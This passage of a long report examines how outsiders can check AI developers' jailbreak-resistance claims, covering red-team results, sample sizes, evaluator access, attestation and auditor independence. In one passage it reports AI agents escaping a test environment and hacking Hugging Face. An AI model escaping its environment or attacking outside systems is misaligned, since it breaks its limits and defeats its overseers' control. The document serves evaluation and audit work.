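| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty | None in FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks; partial progress by UK AISI | They agree on the narrow claim |
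| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% of cyber jailbreaks refused, without classifiers | None in FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks, with the public safeguards on | Not directly comparable, but both can be true |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Continuing improvements to Google's safeguards | 249 universal jailbreaks | Not comparable, because the statement has no measured rate |
| Grok 4.5 | Improvements to every layer since the GAO's tests | 448 universal jailbreaks | In tension, but not a clear contradiction |

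FAR.AI's agreement with Anthropic on Fable 5 supports Anthropic's case, because FAR.AI chose its own attacks and published bad results for other companies. But it supports only the claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find. It can't confirm that Anthropic's safeguards are far better than those of every earlier model, since FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

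OpenAI's own figure of 59% makes its model look weaker than the zero from FAR.AI, an outside tester, although both figures describe the same model. OpenAI tested the model alone and counted each attack separately, while FAR.AI attacked the public system and counted only techniques that worked on most requests in a domain.

SpaceXAI told the GAO that it had strengthened its training, moderation and refusals since the spring. FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 supports this only in biology, where the number of universal jailbreaks fell from ten to zero. In the other four domains, FAR.AI found a similar or larger number for the newer model. SpaceXAI may have made its improvements before Grok 4.3 or after July, or in parts of the consumer app that FAR.AI didn't test. Still, a claim that Grok as a whole had become safer would have been misleading.

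Many self-reports have the same limitation. FAR.AI notes that developers usually compare a model with its own predecessor, which can show progress but not whether the model is as strong as its competitors.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

A government can have as much at stake in a jailbreak test as a company. In September 2025, CAISI, which is part of NIST in the US Commerce Department, compared three models from DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

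President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Department wanted the world to use American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A finding that DeepSeek was as safe as American models would have been awkward for him.

Other evidence supports the basic finding. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, covering cybercrime, misinformation and chemical recipes. R1 blocked none of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%, according to Fortune (2025). The Chinese company Huawei also saw room for improvement and worked with Zhejiang University on DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than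 US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI's set-up favoured the closed US models. It downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers, whereas GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through services where the developer can add filters. This is a fair test for a business that plans to run DeepSeek itself, but not necessarily for someone who uses DeepSeek's own service. When CAISI later evaluated another Chinese model, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it warned that tests through the developer's service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

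The difference may not have mattered much for DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* reports that when FAR.AI attacked the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service, its three methods succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time. That test used a different model and different attacks, but it gives no sign that using DeepSeek's own service would have changed the earlier results.

The evaluation therefore supports the claim that DeepSeek's models resisted a common jailbreak much less well than the US models. It doesn't support Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general, because it covered only one company from one country. In a separate assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, another foreign model, refused most malicious cyber requests even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, although it answered more sensitive biology questions than US models did.

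A low jailbreak rate also offers limited reassurance about a model that people can download, because they can remove its refusals without a jailbreak. CAISI pointed this out about GLM-5.2, and it applies equally to OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the US models in the DeepSeek comparison.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were less capable, particularly at software engineering and cyber tasks. The Commerce Department presented both results as reasons to avoid the models. But lower capability reduces the misuse risk from weak safeguards, since a less capable model gives a criminal less help once its safeguards fail.

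CAISI has also published results that didn't suit the government. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than the cheapest comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. It also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. These findings make it more likely that CAISI's staff report their measurements honestly, even when a politician draws too broad a conclusion from them.

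### What outside testers stand to gain

Security companies have a commercial interest, because they sell protection against the weaknesses they find. The Next Web reported that Cisco tested 15 models on questions about biological weapons and found success rates from 8% to 88%. Both figures are accurate, but a picture caption in the article gave only the 88%, the one likely to sell security software.

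Vendors can also generalise too far from good data. Cisco (2026) argues that common benchmarks systematically understate the risk from attackers who keep a conversation going, because they test single requests. Gemini 3 Pro did worse in the conversation tests by 55 percentage points, but Amazon's Nova Lite did worse in the single-request tests by 35 points. These results support Cisco's narrower point that neither test can stand in for the other, but they don't show that single-request tests always understate the risk.

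A vendor has less reason to distort the ranking of models than the overall level of danger, unless one of the developers is a partner or competitor. F5 (2026), which also sells security products, placed Fable 5 at the top of its August leaderboard and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 tested the models separately from FAR.AI, so their agreement makes both rankings more credible.

Academics need results that other people will read and cite, and a new attack that works is easier to publish than one that fails. They may also want people to use their tools. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the AI Security Lab at the research institute AI4I used its own toolkit, HackAgent, to test Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. The study appeared on 16 June, a week after Fable 5 launched and four days after the model went offline. It came out while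 people were still discussing the model, but the lab had little time for checking. Because HackAgent is open source, other researchers can at least examine the method.

Independent jailbreakers such as Pliny depend on attention even more directly, and a screenshot of a successful jailbreak attracts far more attention than a week of failed attempts. A tester that is also a business partner, as Amazon was in June, can have the opposite incentive, because a damaging report may hurt its own investment.

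Nonprofits want influence. FAR.AI published its leaderboard with a minimum standard for safeguards and suggested that governments could require the AI they buy to meet it. Alarming results make the standard seem more necessary. But FAR.AI also needs developers and governments to trust its measurements. It sent the companies the full report for factual corrections before publication.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, requested the GAO's study and used the results to call for legislation. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes her as saying that a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. The GAO's evidence is weaker than her claim, since its investigators had to assemble the plans and correct for their gaps.

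### How outsiders can make safeguards look too weak

Many of these interests favour a high attack success rate, and a tester can get one by counting useless answers as successes. CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a model can appear to comply while giving the attacker less. Even a detailed answer may be wrong. CAISI's biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, and FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't measure accuracy either.

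This matters less for some newer models. Earlier research found that a jailbreak could make a model less capable, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite later work in which the tax disappeared as models improved, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its usual ability in FAR.AI's tests. A tester can measure the tax by giving the jailbroken model harmless questions of similar difficulty and checking how many it gets right.

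Testing the wrong configuration can be just as misleading. Jailbreaking a model with its classifiers removed doesn't show that the product failed, because customers don't use the model that way. An outside tester may even mistake an answer from Opus 4.8 for one from Fable 5, as Anthropic said Pliny had done.

Testing old versions causes a similar problem. Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models, and the results appeared about half a year after the tests. Those results may not apply to the current Gemini, but Google would have to let someone attack the new version to show that it is safer.

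## What an outsider needs in order to check a jailbreak claim

Anthropic has said that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That claim is specific enough for an outsider to check. Besides an account and a list of hostile prompts, the tester would need to know which system and which cases the figure covers, and have enough access to find out why an attack failed.

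### Fixing the claim and choosing the cases

The tester first has to word the claim so that a result could contradict it. "Blocked" might mean that the classifier stopped the request, or only that the user received nothing harmful. A "case" might be a single prompt or a whole conversation. One testable version is: "When someone uses the technique on a randomly chosen program with a security flaw, the public version of Fable 5 provides no working exploit code in more than 99% of conversations." The tester should publish this wording, including the pass mark, before starting, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

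The tester then records which system the test covers, including the date, the type of account, the settings, and whether an older model answers blocked requests. The model's name alone doesn't identify the system, because developers can change the classifiers and instructions without changing the name.

The test cases should vary as real use does, for example in programming language and type of flaw. The tester lists the possibilities and picks combinations at random. If the developer saw the cases in advance, it could train the classifier on them. When the developer hosts the model, every prompt passes through its servers, so it can see a set of cases once they have been used. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, recommends test environments in which the company can't observe or influence the tests.

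### Why the 99% figure needs 299 cases

Suppose the classifier blocks exactly 99% of cases, which falls just short of "over 99%". The chance that it blocks all of *n* independent cases is 0.99^*n*. The tester wants a classifier this weak to get a perfect score no more than 5% of the time:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

The smallest test that satisfies this has 299 cases. If the classifier blocks all of them, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it blocks more than 99% of such cases. A test that allows one failure needs 473 cases, and one that allows two needs 628. The tester has to choose the size in advance, because adding cases until the classifier passes would give a weak classifier extra chances to pass.

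Requiring a classifier to block all 299 cases is strict. A classifier with a true block rate of 99.5% meets the 99% claim, but it has only a 22% chance of blocking all of them. One to six failures would neither confirm nor refute the claim. Seven or more would be good evidence against it, because a classifier with a true rate of exactly 99% would have that many failures only about 3% of the time.

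The calculation doesn't work if the developer chooses the cases. A developer that knew which variants its classifier blocked could supply 299 of them and get a perfect score, even if half of all other variants got through. An honest developer could cause a similar problem by supplying cases it had used to build the classifier.

Close copies don't count as separate cases either. A test might have 300 prompts made of 30 ideas with ten rewordings each. If the classifier always treats all ten rewordings of an idea alike, the tester has only 30 independent cases, and a perfect score on 30 supports only a block rate above about 90%. The number of independent cases is roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number of rewordings per idea and *r* is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With *r* at 0.5, the 300 prompts count as about 55 independent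 cases, and a perfect score supports a block rate above about 94.6%.

### Adaptive attacks, blind judging and uplift

Even a perfect score on 299 cases covers only one technique, so the tester also needs people or programs that adapt their attacks. These attackers could continue indefinitely, so the tester sets the effort in advance, for example 40 hours each from five people who have broken similar systems. Their results belong in a separate figure because adaptive attempts aren't random draws, and adding them to the 299 would make the percentage meaningless.

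The people who judge the answers shouldn't know which system or setting produced them. The tester can mix in answers already known to be harmful or harmless to measure how often the judges make each kind of mistake. AI judges need this check too. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI describes a case where an automated attacker turned a harmful request into a nearly harmless one and an AI judge still gave the answer a high score for harmfulness.

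When a test finds no failures, the biggest worry is that the judge missed some harmful answers. The judge for FAR.AI's leaderboard missed 23.6% of them. With that judge, a classifier that let through 1% of attacks would appear to let through only 0.76%, so the tester would need 391 clean cases instead of 299 to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. Having experts read all 299 answers might be easier.

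If an attack gets through, the tester measures its uplift by having people attempt the same tasks, including hard ones, with the jailbroken model and with the best other tools. The test needs enough attempts to rule out luck. If people complete six of ten tasks with the jailbroken model and three of ten with the alternative, luck could explain the difference. Even if the two were equally useful, the jailbroken model would account for six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. With 60 and 30 successes out of 100 each, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

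The tester can let others repeat the test by publishing the method, the hours spent, the grading rules and the number of failures of each kind, while keeping working prompts and harmful answers private. Before starting, the tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file of private cases, which is a short code computed from the file that in practice changes if the file does. A government institute or a second laboratory can later receive the file in confidence, check it against the hash and rerun the cases. The developer also needs the transcripts so that it can fix the weaknesses and challenge any mistakes.

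### What different kinds of access can show

| Access | What it can confirm or refute | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user accounts | Can refute "no universal jailbreak" by finding one, and can estimate how often the public product blocks a technique | Why an attack failed |
| Accounts exempt from bans | Can test claims about how long skilled attackers need to get past the model and its classifiers | Whether monitoring would have stopped them sooner |
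| The model without safeguards | Can test claims about uplift and about the harm possible if the safeguards fail | How hard the safeguards are to get past |
| Classifier scores | Can test a claim that a particular classifier stopped an attack, and show how narrowly | Whether it would stop attacks that nobody tried |
| Internal logs | Can test claims about the past, such as hours of testing or which model wrote an answer | Anything the developer didn't record or hand over |

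With an ordinary account, the tester tests the same product an attacker would use, including the bans. But 299 attempts to get exploit code look like abuse, so the developer may close the account long before the test ends. Exempting the account from bans solves this but switches off one of the safeguards. If testers find a jailbreak after 2,000 attempts on an exempt account, and monitoring would normally close an account after 50, a real attacker would have needed at least 40 accounts to make the same number of attempts.

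Classifier scores can show weaknesses that a block rate doesn't. If a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5, the block rate is 100% whether the attacks score 0.97 or 0.52. But attacks at 0.97 are probably far from getting through, while attacks at 0.52 might need only a small change. Seeing the scores also helps testers improve their attacks faster than real attackers could, because real attackers see only that a request failed. Testers should therefore say whether they could see the scores.

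Logs could help settle Anthropic's dispute with Pliny the Liberator over which model wrote the answers. They could also reveal tests that the developer ran and never published. But the developer supplies the logs, so a tester who suspects it of deliberately hiding something needs other evidence that the logs are complete.

### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report test results both without safeguards and with them. A test without safeguards shows what an attacker could gain by getting past them, and a test with safeguards shows how hard that is. The researchers, who work at FAR.AI, describe four possible outcomes:

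| | With safeguards, the model reliably refuses | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, testers find no dangerous abilities | Probably safe to release, even for download | May be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
| Without safeguards, testers find dangerous abilities | May be safe as a restricted online service, if nobody can steal the model | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

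A high refusal rate alone doesn't tell readers whether the model is harmless or whether it is dangerous and depends entirely on its safeguards.

The same reasoning applies to each layer of protection. Suppose two products both stop 99.9% of attacks. In the first, the model refuses 90% and the classifier stops 99% of the rest. In the second, the model refuses none and the classifier stops 99.9%. If somebody finds a way past the classifier, 10% of attacks succeed against the first product and all of them succeed against the second.

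FAR.AI tried the comparison on four older models. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 scored between 70% and 75% on a test of chemistry knowledge with possible dangerous uses. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have made them look equally risky. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used questions mild enough not to trigger them. This was a reasonable substitute, but it may have missed abilities that testing the versions without safeguards would have found.

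Reporting both results may tell attackers which model is most worth breaking. It may also require developers to train a special version of the model for the test, because they often teach a model to refuse and to be helpful at the same time. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to approved government bodies and tell the public at least whether the model crossed a danger threshold set in advance.

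### Whether customers get the tested model

In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with users. OpenAI reversed the update within four days and kept the name GPT-4o throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses this case to show that researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

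One of OpenAI's older interfaces labels each answer with a code that is supposed to identify the set-up behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, for six model names, sending the same prompt from the same account each time. Even the names that OpenAI had tied to a dated version returned between 37 and 163 different codes each. Testers therefore can't use the codes to confirm that a system has stayed the same. The study doesn't show that the models behaved differently, because the codes may change for harmless reasons, such as new hardware, and OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what they mean.

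A tester can check whether a hosted model is genuine by statistically comparing its answers with those of a genuine copy that the tester runs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method. Its questions avoid patterns that would reveal the audit, so a dishonest provider can't easily switch to the genuine model just for the test.

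A provider may also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect this. The method measures how unlikely each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, corrects for settings that affect all the answers, and counts those that are still very unlikely. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider replaced 10% of the answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

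In one of the other three cases, the test never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. This is worrying for jailbreak checks, because a developer is more likely to swap one version of its own model for another than to use a competitor's.

Both methods need the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so outsiders can use these methods only on models that anyone can download. For Fable 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, a tester would have to save some answers during the test and compare them with later answers to the same questions. Ristea and Mavroudis expect such comparisons to catch routine changes eventually. But a developer that knew the questions could adjust a new version to answer them as the old one did.

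An outsider also learns little about safeguards from ordinary answers, because a developer can relax a classifier without changing how the model answers harmless questions. Requests close to the line between allowed and forbidden would be more informative. Suppose the product blocked 180 of 200 such requests during the test and 160 of a fresh 200 after release. If the safeguards had not changed, a gap that large would occur only about 0.5% of the time.

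With **hardware attestation**, the developer runs the model in a protected area of the computer's chips, and the hardware signs a record of the software it loaded. A tester can compare the record from the test with the one customers receive. For a jailbreak claim, the record would have to cover the main model, the classifiers and their thresholds, and the rules for switching to another model. Even then, attestation identifies the code without showing that it is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such system, explains.

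The technology is close to practical use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential computing slowed well-configured systems by only about 1% to 3%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they didn't test whether the protection can be broken. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates attestation as "near-term", meaning roughly two to three years from general use. None of the four providers Ansari studied, which included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offered it with the models they sell online. He attributes this to their product decisions rather than to missing technology.

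Microsoft has a service that publishes which versions of the model, software and system instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI began a closed trial of a related product, Private Inference, in November 2026. OpenAI designed it to protect customers' data, so it won't necessarily let them verify the model.

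Attestation also depends on who controls the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extract secrets from protected chips using a device plugged in between the computer and its memory. These attacks require physical access, so a guarded data centre protects well against strangers but less well against the developer being checked, if the developer runs it.

A developer could instead use a cryptographic proof to show that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026 and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds to check. But producing proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and up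 to 94 times under heavy load. Two months earlier, Ansari had written that proofs of this kind still needed years of research.

Random checks could keep the extra computing manageable. If a developer had to prove which model wrote one answer in 1,000, chosen by someone else after the developer had sent them all, it would need about 7% more computing. Thirty such checks would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that used a different model for 10% of its answers. But proving that Fable wrote an answer wouldn't show that the classifiers had checked it, so the developer would have to prove that separately.

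### The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What auditors could detect | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with classifiers on or off | Basic failures in the safeguards | Already |
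| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the system's inner workings, sample logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Carelessness and selective use of favourable results | By mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and relevant staff | Most concealment, and changes that make earlier findings invalid | Possibly early 2027 |
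| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 would be enough to test the 99% claim. To check that a developer hadn't left out failed jailbreak tests, auditors would need at least AAL-2, where they repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. Even then, they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Some of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit if developers followed this advice.

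The levels apply to whole companies. Some of what auditors would examine, such as whether a developer has trained a model in secret, has little to do with jailbreaks, but other parts directly concern safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can find a company's best-known product well protected while missing a riskier one. A good result for Fable 5, for example, wouldn't cover Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models. Security against theft matters too, because someone who stole a model could run it without the classifiers.

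### What reporting standards would add

An audit takes months, but a developer can improve its next system card immediately. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what a developer should report about tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities so that experts can interpret the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking published results from AI tests in general. The system gathers results and shows whether each one includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete its documentation is, who ran the test, and whether other results are comparable. The researchers applied it to about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and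 scoring method. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

These figures come mostly from tests of ability, so they don't show how well developers report jailbreak tests. But many of the details the two standards cover, such as the exact model version, the settings and the scoring method, would help outsiders check jailbreak claims too. A jailbreak report also needs details specific to attacks on safeguards, such as how skilled the testers were and how many hours they spent.

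Testers can also underestimate a model's abilities by failing to get its best performance, or overestimate its safeguards by attacking them half-heartedly. Both mistakes make a product seem safer than it is, so a developer has little commercial reason to correct either.

### What no check can prove

No test can prove that a model has no jailbreaks. A classifier that passes the 299-case test may still let through almost 1% of attempts, and an attacker may find a different technique that works every time. At the test's 95% confidence level, about one in 20 classifiers that block exactly 99% of attempts would pass by luck.

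A result also may not hold after the next update. Even if the model stays the same, a developer can change a classifier's threshold or send some requests to another model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, monitor the parts that change fastest, and withdraw a finding once its conditions no longer apply. For the 99% claim, that would mean repeating the test with new cases whenever Anthropic changed the model, the classifier or the rules for switching to Opus.

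## Who pays, who has access and who may publish

A developer can influence the published results of a well-designed test without changing the test cases. It can hire a tester it expects to be lenient, limit what the tester may examine, or refuse permission to publish a bad result. Other industries have used outside auditors for much longer than AI companies, and an experiment in India measured how auditors' reports change when the companies they audit no longer choose or pay them.

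### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors can lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even with these rules, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. The price was often below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

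The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor drawn at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated some of the measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a check was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
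- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by the agency's.

At the plants that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new system, false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

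The researchers introduced all four parts together, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one separately. The experiment doesn't show, for example, that central payment would work without the repeat checks.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries, and jailbreak tests are harder to check than pollution readings. Two honest measurements of the same chimney should roughly agree, so a consistent gap suggests a problem with the auditor. If a second team finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first team may have been lenient, less skilled or less lucky. A second team can more easily recheck the routine parts of a test, by rerunning the fixed cases or regrading a sample of the answers.

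Random checks also deter cheating less when there are few audits. If each report has a 20% chance of a check, an auditor who falsifies 15 reports has a 96% chance of facing at least one. An AI evaluator with two clients would have only a 36% chance. With so few leading developers, rechecking part of every audit would make sense.

AI evaluators may also be more honest to begin with, because they have scientific reputations to protect. Nobody has measured how often they slant their reports. But the same auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly under one system than under the other, which is a good reason not to rely on character alone.

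### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Each company promised technical controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to develop standards together. Unless those standards change this, each company can still pick its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

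Anthropic had made its first choice eleven days earlier. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, so they can follow a model's development and talk to the people building it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and both companies plan to work with others, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

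Accenture ordinarily helps companies and governments use AI, including Anthropic's models. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that standard. A harsh report on Claude's safeguards could damage a relationship worth more than the audit and worry clients Accenture had helped to adopt Claude.

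Some evidence from finance suggests that this matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. This doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient with Anthropic, and Accenture's clients would also have reason to complain if it missed a serious weakness.

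Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from a pool or from governments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a pool, funded by the leading developers and started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The new system in Gujarat combined central payment with random assignment. If developers paid into a pool but chose their own evaluators, a strict evaluator could still lose work to a lenient one. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides when one is appropriate.

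Purely random assignment could send a biology specialist to test cyber safeguards. An independent body could avoid this by drawing from a list of evaluators qualified for each subject. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

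METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks and other critics have still questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have also given it free model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. These are worth money, and the companies could stop providing them. Even so, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low.

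### When evaluators need to be invited back

Evaluators who need access to a developer's systems have a reason to avoid upsetting the developer, even if it doesn't pay them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It invited two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, the groups said they had planned to spend two days at the company but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

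Both groups stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

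A developer can also limit an evaluation's scope. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic has good reasons to protect its customers' conversations, but without access to those conversations, METR would struggle to check a claim that monitoring had caught most real jailbreakers. An evaluator can at least keep readers from overestimating what it checked by listing the access it requested but didn't get.

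### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for putting safety first. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thought the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this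 as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the breach went beyond what they had described in their letter. It denied ever firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In an earlier statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company accused them of mishandling information "outside established company procedures".

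Outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but shared something he shouldn't have. Even if OpenAI had a valid reason to fire him, the firing could have made his former colleagues afraid to talk to evaluators. The company hasn't published what the further breach was, perhaps to protect the researchers' privacy or its own secrets. The researchers want to protect their reputations, and OpenAI wants to show that it treats safety staff fairly.

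An employee who reads both accounts still doesn't know what they may tell an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing rules on what staff may share and letting someone outside the company review any punishment for talking to an evaluator. A few days after the dismissals became public, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private.

### Who approves the report

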